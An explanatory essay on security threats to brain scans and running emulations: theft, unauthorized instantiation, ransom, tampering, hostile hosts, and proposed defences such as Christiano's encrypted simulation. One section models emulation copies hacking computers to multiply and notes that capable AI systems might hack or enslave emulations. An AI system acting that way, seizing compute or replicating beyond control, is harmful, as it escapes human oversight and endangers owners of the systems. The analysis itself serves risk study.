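# Computer security threats to stored brain scans and running emulations

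## What a stored scan and a running emulation are, and how they could be attacked

Whole brain emulation is the proposed process of scanning a particular brain in detail and running a software model, called an emulation, that works as that brain did. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, defines the standard as a model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. He adds that its builders could achieve this by copying the brain, without necessarily understanding how it produces intelligence. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so nobody has attacked an emulation. But if the process ever works, a person will exist as stored files and a running program on somebody's computers, and thieves and saboteurs have long experience attacking both. The harm each kind of attack could do depends on which files exist and what they contain.

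An imitation of a person is different from an emulation and much easier to make. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation only if it also produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model would pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up, because a diary contains far less information than the writer's brain. Someone who stole the diary could build a decent imitation of the writer, but an emulation would require data from the brain itself, and only some kinds of brain data would be enough.

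### From brain tissue to a running mind

Ideally the work starts while the person is alive, with recordings of neurons as they fire. Surgeons can record around a hundred neurons at once through a single probe, out of some 86 billion in the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain individually will never be feasible. A file from this stage might help someone check a model, but nobody could rebuild a person from it.

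Everything else has to come from the brain after death. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place, remove the brain, and cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). No file exists yet, but all the later files are made from this tissue, and anyone who has it and the microscopes can make them. The need for microscopes protects the tissue well for now. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one human brain within a decade would take roughly 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

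Electron microscopes then photograph the sections one after another. In a newer method, expansion microscopy, a gel swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Fluorescent labels can also mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue. Either method produces a stack of images, which for a human brain would take up zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

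Software then aligns the images, traces each neuron from image to image and marks the synapses. Human proofreaders correct the places where it has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. A connectome made with electron microscopes shows little about which signalling chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors are at a synapse, or which ion channels are in the cell's membrane. These details determine how strongly one cell affects another.

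To turn the map into something that runs, researchers must give every neuron an equation and set its parameters, such as how quickly the cell recovers after firing and how strong each synapse is. In small animals, they can tune these values to match recordings of activity. For a human brain, they would have to predict most of them from structure and molecules, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, calls this the functionalization problem and ranks it as the field's main obstacle today. Solving it would produce a finished model, stored as another file or set of files with all the parameters filled in.

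Last, an operator starts the model on a host, meaning the computers that run it and whoever controls them. A brain needs a body and an environment, so the host also runs software that turns simulated light and sound into signals for the sensory neurons, turns the output of the motor neurons into movement or speech, and supplies bodily signals such as hormones. The emulation is now a process whose state changes from moment to moment, and if it works as intended, its connections also change as it learns. The operator can save its complete state at any time as a snapshot and later restart the emulation from there. Starting an emulation from a snapshot or from stored scan data is called instantiation.

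A snapshot would be the worst of these files to have stolen, because it restores the person as they were when it was saved, including whatever they had learned since the scan. The finished model restores them as they were when the brain was fixed. The raw images would be enough only for a thief with the money and skill to repeat the tracing and modelling. Images good enough for the owner's engineers would be good enough for such a thief, because in humans nearly all the information those steps use has to come from the tissue. The simulated body and surroundings hardly matter, since a thief could supply replacements.

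It is harder to say whether a connectome alone would be enough to recreate a person. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a model, published in 2024 by a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that combined the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly, about 140,000 neurons, with simple equations for each cell. When the researchers fed sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, the activity that spread through the network matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. So wiring plus generic rules can reproduce a feeding circuit. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and a feeding response is far simpler than a person's memories. On present evidence, a human connectome alone would probably not be enough to recreate anyone, though I would not rely on that to protect my own.

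No one could build an emulation from a hospital MRI, because its resolution is too coarse. Its smallest picture element is roughly a millimetre across, while Zanichelli and colleagues put the resolution needed to trace synapses at 10 to 20 nanometres. One cubic millimetre contains a thousand trillion cubes 10 nanometres wide. Automated tracing of about that volume of human cortex found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, all of which an MRI would record as a single value. The best research scanners reach about half a millimetre, which reduces the volume covered by each value eightfold but is still far too coarse to trace synapses.

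Researchers at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain and, as Schons recounts, extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head. The model's simulated blood-oxygen signal correlated at 0.75 with the real one across the cortex, but only after the team had tuned the model to that kind of data, and none of its synapses were copied from real ones. The result was not an emulation of the author in any sense that matters here. A leaked MRI can still do harm, but not by letting someone emulate the person scanned.

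### Four threats and four attackers

Security engineers usually try to protect three properties of data. Confidentiality means that the data stay secret, integrity that they stay unaltered, and availability that people can use them when they need them. A threat model states what needs protecting, from whom, and how those people could attack it.

A stored scan is the data from a brain, or the model built from them, kept as files and not running. It can be stolen, when somebody copies the files out without permission (exfiltration), or leaked, when an administrator leaves them exposed by mistake. Both are failures of confidentiality. The original stays where it was, so the owner may never find out. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a 2014 paper by Sandberg that lists illicit copying among the violations an emulation might be unable to detect.

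Unauthorized instantiation means running a scan without permission. A thief with a working scan could start the person up, question them, put them to work, or run many copies at once. Ordinary data theft, such as stealing medical records to read them, has no close equivalent. Unauthorized instantiation is also mostly a confidentiality threat, since the thief needs the file first, but a storage company that holds the scan lawfully could start it without stealing anything.

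Ransom attacks target availability. Ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data to extort payment from its owner, could encrypt a stored scan like any other file. An attacker could also halt a running emulation and demand money to restart it, and the emulated person could do nothing to help themselves while halted. Threatening to publish the scan would put confidentiality at risk too.

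Tampering breaks integrity. An attacker could falsify what reaches the mind, so that it sees and hears things that are not there, or use control of the host to change the mind directly. Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who wrote in 2015 that the manager of a simulated world could adjust the psychological parameters of a being inside it, rearrange its surroundings, or go back to an earlier save point. Going back to a save point would erase everything the emulation had learned since. The emulation would also find this hard to notice, because any clock or diary it consulted might be running on the same machine.

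Criminals are the obvious suspects for ransom and for selling stolen scans. A state might want a copy of an official or a dissident to interrogate, and the size of the files and the cost of running them would deter a government less than a gang. Insiders, such as a technician at the scanning laboratory or an administrator at the storage firm, already have access that they could misuse. Sandberg, in a passage that Chomanski quotes, points out that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, whose survival depends on hardware it may not control. A hostile host could therefore carry out all four attacks without breaking into anything, which is why theorists argue over who should be allowed to host emulations.

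### How far the science has come

So far the technology exists in pieces, and mostly for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete wiring diagrams of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, along with fully proofread maps of the adult fruit fly's brain. Several teams have imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish, and proofreading was under way in 2025. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and its original release included only 104 proofread cells. No laboratory has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Models of the worm reproduce some basic movements in a simulated body, but Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that no existing brain model deserves to be called fully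 biologically accurate.

Schons's 2026 essay estimates that a good emulation of an animal with under a million neurons is three to eight years away, and that a first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, also gives three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and "a few decades" for humans. The two forecasts are not fully independent, since one of the institute's investigators co-wrote the survey that Schons led. They are closer to the judgement of one group of people who work on the problem, and they are partly guesswork, as Schons says of his own figures.

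Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, not copies of particular people, because their builders will have to pool data from many brains. An attacker could still halt, deceive or copy such an emulation, but could not steal an identifiable person's mind until someone had emulated a specific person. That would be harder, and Schons calls the accuracy it would require "absolutely unclear."

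### Doubts that it would work, or be conscious

Emulation may never work. In another passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg lists the assumptions that have to hold. One is functionalism, the view that a mind depends on what its parts do rather than what they are made of. Another is scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, a modeller can safely ignore anything finer. If the behaviour of individual molecules matters everywhere, a scan at 10 nanometres may miss part of the person.

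Chomanski cites Tyler Bancroft's (2013) argument that we have to take the possibility of a conscious simulation seriously because brain cells obey physical laws, mathematics can describe them as precisely as anyone likes, and a computer can solve the equations. Chomanski also reports Eric Mandelbaum's (2022) objections that consciousness may arise from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical formats, or may need the particular hardware that brains use. Developers would then have to copy the brain in much finer detail than they plan to, possibly below the level of the neuron. Chomanski assumes only that the chance of creating a conscious emulation is high enough to deserve serious ethical thought. That assumption seems about right for security as well. Bancroft's argument supports the claim that a computer could reproduce what a brain does, but it gives much less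 support to the claim that the emulation would be conscious.

Some of these threats would remain even if an emulation felt nothing. If it behaved exactly as the original did, a thief who started it could still get it to reveal a password or a family secret, and could have it telephone the original's relatives. Ransom would still work, as long as someone was willing to pay for the files. But halting the emulation or feeding it a false world would not harm the emulation itself, and would wrong only the people who owned it or cared about it.

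## What theorists say the security of emulations depends on

Theorists worry about two kinds of attacker. Outsiders could break into other people's machines and steal computing time or minds, while hosts already control the machines that emulations run on. Defences against outsiders do not always work against hosts, and a few leave the emulation more exposed to its host.

### If computing time is easy to steal

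*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) covers features that could make the technology catastrophically dangerous and policies that could make it safer. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, and Anders Sandberg also wrote the 2013 feasibility paper. They conclude that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the upper hand in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can in practice enforce their property rights in CPU cycles (processor time), but that its arrival is more likely to destabilize relations between states if cycles are ultimately easy to steal.

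Criminals already steal computing time, mostly for routine purposes such as sending spam. Emulations would make that time more valuable, for a reason Peter Eckersley gave in an interview with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to its notes, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A billionaire who leads badly cannot do much with his money, because an organisation needs leadership. An emulation could use extra resources to make copies of itself, which would share its goals and need little management, so a thousand times the resources could mean a thousand times the capacity. On that reasoning, someone who stole a weekend of a data centre's computing time could use it to run a workforce of emulations.

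The thief could set part of that workforce to breaking into more computers. Suppose each copy captures enough machines in a month to run *g* more copies, while owners recover a fraction *r* of the captured machines. The number of copies multiplies by 1 + *g* − *r* every month. With *g* at 1 and *r* at 0.1, one copy becomes about 2,200 within a year. With *g* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.2, a thousand copies fall to about 280 in the same time. These figures are only illustrative, and real rates would not stay constant. But whether the copies multiply or die out depends on whether *g* is larger than *r*, so a modest shift in the balance between attack and defence could matter a great deal.

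The number of copies thieves can run is also limited by how much computing power they can reach and how much each copy needs, so the limit is lower while processors are slow. This fits another of Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions, that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less sure that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, which would mean more emulations at the start.

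According to a forum thread about the paper, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, one of its scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins". Taken literally, this describes a world in which *r* is close to zero and nobody can count on keeping control of a computer. A government that saw a rival's copies multiplying would have to assume that its own machines were next, which would give it a reason to strike first. Eckersley raised this danger in the May interview, saying that groups of emulations with reason to fear each other may have an incentive to attack first, and that the attacks may escalate in ways nobody anticipates.

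But if attackers always won, a thief could not keep the stolen machines, because the next thief would take them. Raiding would be endless, and nobody would stay in charge for long. To end up with everything, one attacker would have to get in everywhere first and then repair the flaws they had used. Owners could also still physically unplug the machines. Easy theft of computing is therefore a good reason to expect instability, which is all that Eckersley and Sandberg claim, but a weaker reason to expect a single conqueror.

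A poster on a science-fiction project's forum argues, reasonably, that if capable AI systems not based on brain scans arrive well before emulations do, they could probably hack or enslave emulations relatively easily.

Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, expects no large-scale violence from an emulation, partly because anyone planning it would stand out by using an extraordinary amount of power and making suspicious hardware purchases. Those signs might expose an attacker who paid for all the computing, but one who ran copies on thousands of hacked servers would spread the electricity use across the owners' bills.

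### What a stolen mind would be worth

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap to make and applies standard results from economics and other sciences to the society that follows. He expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, which he calls mind-theft, because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets or the loss of what somebody had invested in them. He also says they would have many strategies for avoiding it.

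He expects that some emulations would let anyone copy and run them. The book even describes "open-source" lovers, available to every emulation. Because anyone may copy these emulations, the threat to confidentiality disappears. A stranger could still run a copy and mistreat it, though, and the copy would remember agreeing to be public but would not have agreed to the mistreatment.

Hanson gives a reason to expect little slavery. Once builders have scanned about a thousand people who compete for jobs, and have found about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. If the hardware costs $1 an hour and the work earns $1.50, a slaveholder who pays for the hardware makes 50 cents an hour, which also has to cover guarding the slave. If the work earns $4, the top of Hanson's range, the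 slaveholder makes $3, so the argument is much stronger when wages are close to the cost of the hardware.

It also assumes that the slaveholder pays for the hardware. A thief who had stolen both the mind and the computing time would keep the whole $1.50. Hanson's reassurance about slavery therefore depends on owners being able to protect their processors, which is the condition Eckersley and Sandberg set out. Low wages also don't deter someone who wants to copy an official to extract secrets, or to copy an enemy to hurt the copy.

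Theft looks like a greater risk in the early years. Until about a thousand people have competing emulations, wages would be higher, and Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers. Copies would therefore be worth most to thieves in this period, when their owners would also have the least practice in protecting them.

### Publishing the software

Eckersley and Sandberg think the case for openness also depends on security. In their view, making the technology open would make it safer if the people who run emulations can keep their computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They point to some arguments that the computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend working towards emulation with open scientific methods and open-source software.

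In the May interview, Eckersley said that private development of AI could concentrate power in a small group of people, and that openness might prevent this. The same would be true of emulation software that everyone had, but only if a would-be attacker still had to buy computers to run it. If he could steal the computers, publication would have given him everything else he needed.

Publishing the program that runs emulations would also remove a protection for people whose scans are stored on a server. A stolen scan is of little use without a program that can run it, so while the program is secret, a thief must steal that too or write one. Carboncopies expects the early stages of the whole process to be open-source. Publishing the program would not reveal anyone's scan, just as anybody can read how an encryption program works without learning the keys, but it would leave the scan's secrecy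 as its owner's main protection.

Eckersley's account of ordinary hardware, given a little over two months after the May interview, casts some doubt on the hopeful case. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015) reports that he is among the researchers who believe truly secure systems will require engineers to rebuild hardware from the ground up. An attacker can learn about what a processor is doing from the time it takes, the power it uses and the radio signals it gives off. Computers also contain smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has rigorously re-engineered them to withstand modern attacks.

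On this account, the insecurity is deep but avoidable. In May, Eckersley had said that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted "all the way down", but that nobody does because such machines are less convenient to work with. Security therefore depends on whether the people who build the first human emulation accept that inconvenience. Eckersley thought that corporate AI researchers had incentives to be first but few to be secure. Emulation teams will probably have the same incentives unless somebody imposes different rules on them. Neither Eckersley nor Sandberg settled by argument whether attackers or defenders are gaining in general, but people can measure this.

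He also left open whether it is safer for everyone to run the same heavily defended system, which is hard to break but fails everywhere at once, or a variety of systems. A population made of copies of a few people would also share psychological weaknesses, so a lie that fools one copy would probably fool the others like it. An attacker with a stolen copy could practice the lie on it in private.

### The host as the attacker

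Keeping outsiders out of a data centre would not protect an emulation from its own host. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014), Sandberg warns that anyone with access could erase, alter or secretly copy an emulation. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, he asks for strict privacy protection, and for emulated people to have legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. He adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant machines might help.

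Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that someone who runs a simulated world has "godlike powers" over a being inside it, and therefore a god's obligations to it. They say people who bring such a being into existence would owe it more than they ordinarily owe human strangers, something like what a parent owes a child. This counters hosts who claim they may treat an emulation as they like because they made it. It might even apply to a thief, who by starting a stolen scan has arguably created the copy that wakes up. These obligations protect an emulation only from people who care about meeting them.

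Owning its hardware protects an emulation best when it also has physical control of that hardware. An emulation running on its own machine in its own locked room has no host to fear, though it must keep outsiders out without a security staff. If it owns a server in another company's building, that company's employees can still copy or halt it. A court could award damages afterwards if anyone discovered the copying, but an emulation that the employees had halted could not sue.

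Many emulations might not be able to live apart anyway. Hanson calculates that emulations running a thousand times faster than people must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because signals take time to travel. He expects most emulations to crowd into a few dense cities. Those that stayed at home would then lose touch with friends and work, and most would end up on somebody else's infrastructure.

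### Encrypting a running mind

In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the computer scientist Paul Christiano explains how encrypted simulation could work in principle, so that a host could compute every step of a mind without seeing it. His main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program without changing what it does. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Cryptographers can use this to hide a secret key inside a program that anyone can run. Christiano would put the person inside such a program, together with a virtual home that the person controls.

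To run the person for one step, the host supplies an input and the person's current state, which is encrypted and signed. The program checks the signature with its hidden key, decrypts the state and computes the next moment of the person's life. It then encrypts and signs the new state and returns it to the host, which stores only encrypted data. If the host changes that data, the signature check fails and the program will not run. The host therefore cannot read or alter the mind, and since the person controls the home, the host cannot dictate what they see and hear there.

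For now this is too slow to be practical. Christiano puts the slowdown from obfuscation at about ten billion, so an emulation that would otherwise run at normal human speed would take more than 300 years to think for one second. He would therefore obfuscate only a small controller and do most of the work with faster methods, such as homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them. He guesses that the slowdown from homomorphic encryption would eventually be between a hundred and a thousand. He would not be surprised if the slowdown for the whole scheme fell to a factor of two, but he also thinks 10 or 10,000 quite plausible. If Hanson is right that workers would earn at most about four times the cost of their hardware, even a factor of 10 would be unaffordable, because they would need ten times as much hardware. Christiano expects that most digital people will never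 use the scheme.

A host could delete an emulated person, run several copies of them, or rewind them to an earlier saved state. Rewinding is the least obvious danger. The host could start the person from the same snapshot a billion times, with a different message each time, until one message persuaded them to give up a secret. They would remember none of the failed attempts. Christiano says that no program on a classical computer can prevent this, because the host can always copy whatever the program has stored and run it again from that point.

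He therefore adds a small tamper-resistant device with a key and a counter. The device signs each input together with the current count, then advances the counter. The person's program accepts an input only if it carries the signature for the right step. A host cannot get two different inputs signed for the same step, so unauthorized copies cannot branch off from the person's single history. The scheme depends on the device, and researchers have broken protected processors in the laboratory.

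A commenter on *Secure homes for digital people*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the device also creates a problem for backups. The program would treat starting an old backup as a forbidden rewind. Recovering the person would require feeding the backup every signed input since it was made, in order, and a hostile host would be unlikely to supply those inputs. The host could therefore delete the person, and the backups that friends had kept elsewhere would not run. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save an archive copy every five minutes of their subjective time, but under this scheme those archives would be of little use.

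A reply in the same thread argues that the trade is worth making, because a host that could only run a person honestly would have no reason to steal them, and because dying is better than being coerced by extreme means. The first reason may hold for hosts who want to make money from stolen minds, but it does not cover a host who wants the person dead, and the commenter's worry was that the scheme makes killing easier. The scheme could let a backup start once trusted people certify that the main copy is gone, but the person would lose everything since the backup was made, and anyone who could corrupt those trusted people could make copies.

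### Competing protectors

The legal remedies need people to enforce them, and Chomanski thinks Sandberg has overlooked who those people would be. Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, in which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, only A can supply it, and A is free to withhold it. An emulation could be vulnerable in this way to the host that supplies its computing time. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. An emulation becomes less vulnerable if more independent hosts can supply what it needs, if it needs the thing less, or if rules limit the host's freedom to refuse.

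Chomanski then tells a story about a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow into a person. The person would carry a hidden device that only Balthasar controls, which could alter their personality or kill them. Balthasar could accept if everyone could be relied on to act justly, but not if everyone were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks the ethics of creating an emulation depend on what would restrain whoever has that power over it.

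Restraining hosts through licences, inspections and punishments gives power over emulations to officials who may be as selfish or ignorant as the hosts. Chomanski cites research that found no effect of mandatory reporting and child protection investigations on children's wellbeing. He also finds little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect research participants, and doubts that voters would make much effort to find out how emulations were faring.

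This is a fair warning, but he relies on it too much. Studies that find no benefit from investigations do not show that children would be just as safe without any investigations. An inspector can also help without being a better person than the host. If abuse could happen only when both were corrupt, adding an inspector would always reduce the risk. The main problem is that an inspector who can look inside the machine can probably also copy what is there, and then either the inspector or the host could do the harm alone. Hanson imagines police avoiding this by sending in short-lived copies of themselves that study private information and report only violations of the law, but somebody would have to run those copies too.

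Chomanski's own proposal relies on competition. Emulations that can work could use their earnings to buy protection from competing agencies, and leave any agency that served them badly. Alternatively, they could choose their citizenship, and states would compete to treat them well for the tax revenue. Agencies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, since each one is a potential customer. They might find secret laboratories by monitoring energy use, though this has the same problem with stolen computing as Carboncopies' argument.

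His proposal works best against a host that threatens to halt an emulation or charges it too much. If one host in twenty would refuse service unreasonably, and hosts decide independently, the chance that two in a row refuse is one in 400. But each move also adds a host that could secretly keep and misuse a copy. An emulation moves by sending its data to a new host and asking the old one to delete them, and it cannot check from outside that the old host did. If each host has a one-in-twenty chance of keeping and misusing a copy, the chance that at least one has done so is about 23 percent after five hosts and about 40 percent after ten.

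A copy left behind when an emulation changes hosts remembers deciding to leave but is still under the old host's control, with no exit and perhaps no way to tell anyone. Competition between hosts would protect that copy only if the old host could not run it, which requires something like Christiano's counter or a host that actually deletes the emulation's files. Chomanski's market for protection therefore depends on the kind of technical protection that he hoped it could make less important.

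Competition would do even less to stop outside thieves, since they are not competing for an emulation's business. Agencies would have a reason to guard against thefts that customers hear about, but an undetected copy would not hurt an agency's business, and customers could not tell which agency was better at preventing such copies. At the wages Hanson expects, emulations could not pay for much protection against a government. Hanson also expects firms to be larger and to have higher market shares than they do now, and a few giant protectors would be harder to leave than the many independent ones Chomanski has in mind.

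A stored scan or a halted emulation cannot shop around for a provider. Chomanski meets a similar problem with emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, and suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep some of the damages. He admits that this could give those people a reason to want abuse to happen. The same rule could cover stored scans, but someone would have to discover a theft before anyone could sue.

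In a footnote he adds that if an emulation were the same person as the original, people could sign contracts for its protection before their scans. Some people have already had their brains stored in the hope of revival. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on long-term preservation, out of 46 invited. Respondents thought emulation was the method most likely to be developed first for reviving people preserved by today's methods, but they disagreed over whether it would be a genuine revival. The researchers warn that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists. Anyone whose preserved brain becomes an emulation will depend on a contract signed decades earlier with an organisation that could not have known who the hosts would be.

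### Would a self-erase function help?

Prisco (2012), in *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, quotes the science fiction writer Nigel Seel, who warns that people lose control the moment they permit a brain scan, because anyone who gets access can copy or hack the result. Seel compares the scan to money, which is also data on a network and which banks do not always keep safe. The comparison understates the risk to emulations. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment or make good the loss, and the customer can see that money has gone. Nobody can make a thief give back a copied scan, and the original file looks the same after the theft.

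Prisco, like Seel, wants his upload to have strong encryption, a remote location-finder, and a function that erases it if somebody steals it. Encryption protects a stored scan as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. The other two functions can't act until a program runs the file, so a thief can copy it and disconnect the computer first. If one copy then erases itself, the thief still has the others. Self-erasure could work only inside something like Christiano's sealed program, where a thief could not run the mind without also running the code that erases it.

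If a function for erasing stolen emulations did work, it would also give attackers a way to kill. Anyone who stole the means of sending the erase signal could use it on the rightful copy as easily as on a stolen one. In the May interview, Eckersley discussed a similar device for military drones, a code that shuts the drone down. He pointed out that attackers could steal the keys, and that the drone's operator could defeat the code by wrapping part of the drone in aluminium foil to block its antennas. An emulation that erased itself whenever it lost contact with home would be worse still, because an attacker could kill it by cutting the cable. A host that wanted someone dead could also fake the signs of a theft to trigger the erasure.

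Eckersley also mentioned requiring several keys. Suppose five friends each hold a key, any three of them together can send the signal, and each key has an independent one-in-ten chance of falling into an attacker's hands. The chance that the attacker gets three or more is then just under 1 percent. However, the owner must reach three friends before erasing a stolen copy, which may have been running for days by then.

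Leaving out the erasing would be better. A copy that refused to run without a fresh signature would be almost as useless to a thief, and there would be no erase signal to steal. An attacker could still freeze the person by blocking the signatures, but friends could restart the person once the signatures got through, if the host had not deleted the files.

### How much argument alone can settle

Some of these conclusions follow from how files and programs work, so they hold whatever emulations turn out to be like. On ordinary computers, a host that can run a mind can save its state and run it again, unless something outside the host's control prevents it. An emulation that moves to a new host cannot check from there that the old copy was deleted. Protection against rewinding makes it harder to restore backups. New technology could still change some of these conclusions. Christiano thinks small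 quantum computers could probably prevent copying without a trusted manufacturer. He gives his proposal at least an 85 percent chance of working, but says it needs new ideas and more analysis.

The claims about safety and world politics have weaker support. Eckersley and Sandberg describe what would follow if computing cycles were easy to steal, but they don't quantify how easy would be too easy. Hanson's predictions assume cheap copying, little regulation and competitive markets, and most of them could fail if a government restricted copying. The theorists are also not fully independent of one another. Sandberg co-wrote the argument about stolen cycles and is Chomanski's main source for the danger from hosts. Christiano's scheme comes from a blog post, and a note under the LessWrong copy describes it as a fun cryptography problem, not "Serious Business".

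Researchers can study part of this now, without an emulation, by measuring how often attackers get into well-defended computers and how long they stay there, and by testing whether tamper-resistant hardware resists tampering. They cannot yet test what emulated workers would earn or whether states would strike first at each other's copies.

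## What a thief would have to take and run

A thief would have to copy a very large file and then find computers that can run it. No one has emulated a human brain yet, but existing brain samples and simulations allow rough estimates of the file's size and the computing power needed.

### Which file to take

The largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex, produced over 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of images. A whole brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging it at the same detail would produce about 1.7 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming pixels 10 nanometres wide that take two bytes each. They also cite an estimate that the world's total storage was about 16 zettabytes in 2025, so one person's raw images would fill at least a tenth of it.

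A 10-gigabit line moves 1.25 gigabytes a second. A thief with the whole line to themselves could copy a terabyte in about 13 minutes and a petabyte in 9 days, but the raw images would take about 43,000 years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe software that shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without spoiling the later tracing of neurons. That would cut the images to about 13 exabytes (13,000 petabytes), which would still take about 340 years to copy.

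A wiring map is far smaller, because it records only which neurons connect and how strongly. Suppose the file lists, for each neuron, the neurons it sends signals to. Five bytes can identify any one of 86 billion neurons, and a sixth can hold the synapse's strength. A brain with 100 trillion synapses then needs 600 terabytes, which the line would carry in under six days. Estimates of the number of synapses go up to 1,000 trillion, which would mean 6 petabytes and about eight weeks to transfer.

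The usual starting point for estimating the size of a working model is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It estimates how much memory a model would need at different levels of biological detail. A model of spiking neurons, which treats each cell as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires, would take 8 petabytes. An electrophysiological model, which splits each cell into compartments and tracks the electrical state of each, would take 10 petabytes. The roadmap also allows one zettabyte for the compressed images of a whole brain, a good guess given how much data the cortex sample later produced.

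*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that the state of a running emulation is 3 to 5 petabytes. The estimate relies mainly on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, and an AI model did much of the arithmetic, so it deserves less trust than a published calculation. Still, it is within a factor of about three of the 2008 figures.

| File | Size | Copying time at 10 gigabits a second |
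|---|---|---|
| Working model of a mouse brain | 1–2 terabytes | 13–27 minutes |
| Human wiring map, 100 trillion synapses | 0.6 petabytes | 6 days |
| State of a running human emulation (2026 estimate) | 3–5 petabytes | 4–7 weeks |
| Human model, spiking neurons (2008) | 8 petabytes | 2½ months |
| Human model, electrophysiology (2008) | 10 petabytes | 3 months |
| Human model that tracks proteins (2008) | 10 exabytes | 250 years |
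| Human brain images, compressed 128-fold | 13 exabytes | 340 years |
| Human brain images, raw | 1.7 zettabytes | 43,000 years |

A thief would want the finished model or a snapshot. Either is roughly 200,000 times smaller than the raw images and already contains the results of the most expensive work. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that human proofreaders would cost another $7–21 billion. Automated tracing has improved since then and should lower the cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a running mouse model would need only one or two terabytes, so a thief could copy it in less than half an hour.

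A rival laboratory might want images or recordings to improve its own models, with no interest in the person they came from. MxSchons GmbH's *Press & Media*, a page for journalists from the company that coordinated the survey, names experimental data as the field's bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Data from part of a brain would be enough, and the images of one cubic millimetre would take 13 days to copy.

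These times would shrink if the working model itself compressed well. They would also shrink after the first theft, because a thief who already had one snapshot would need to take only what had changed since. They matter much less to insiders, who might be able to carry the data out on drives. Eight petabytes fit on 400 drives of 20 terabytes each, which would fit in a van.

The files would be larger if an emulation needed more biological detail. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, list ion concentrations, receptor densities and the chemical tags that cells attach to proteins among the things that characterize the brain's state. If a faithful model had to track all the brain's proteins, its file would be a thousand times larger than the file for an electrophysiological model, and an outsider could hardly steal it over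 a network. Uncertainty about how much detail is needed makes it hard to forecast emulation or to say how well an emulation's size would protect it from theft.

### What the file needs around it

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to learning the weights of an artificial neural network, the numbers it acquires in training. Running either also requires the rules for using the numbers. A thief who took only the wiring map would have to supply those rules and the missing parameters.

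Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over the next few seconds, but they know much less about how synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and weeks. An emulation that left out these synaptic changes could not form new memories and, according to the post, would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. It would be useless as a worker, but an interrogator might still get something from it by asking one question, noting the answer, and restarting from the same snapshot for the next.

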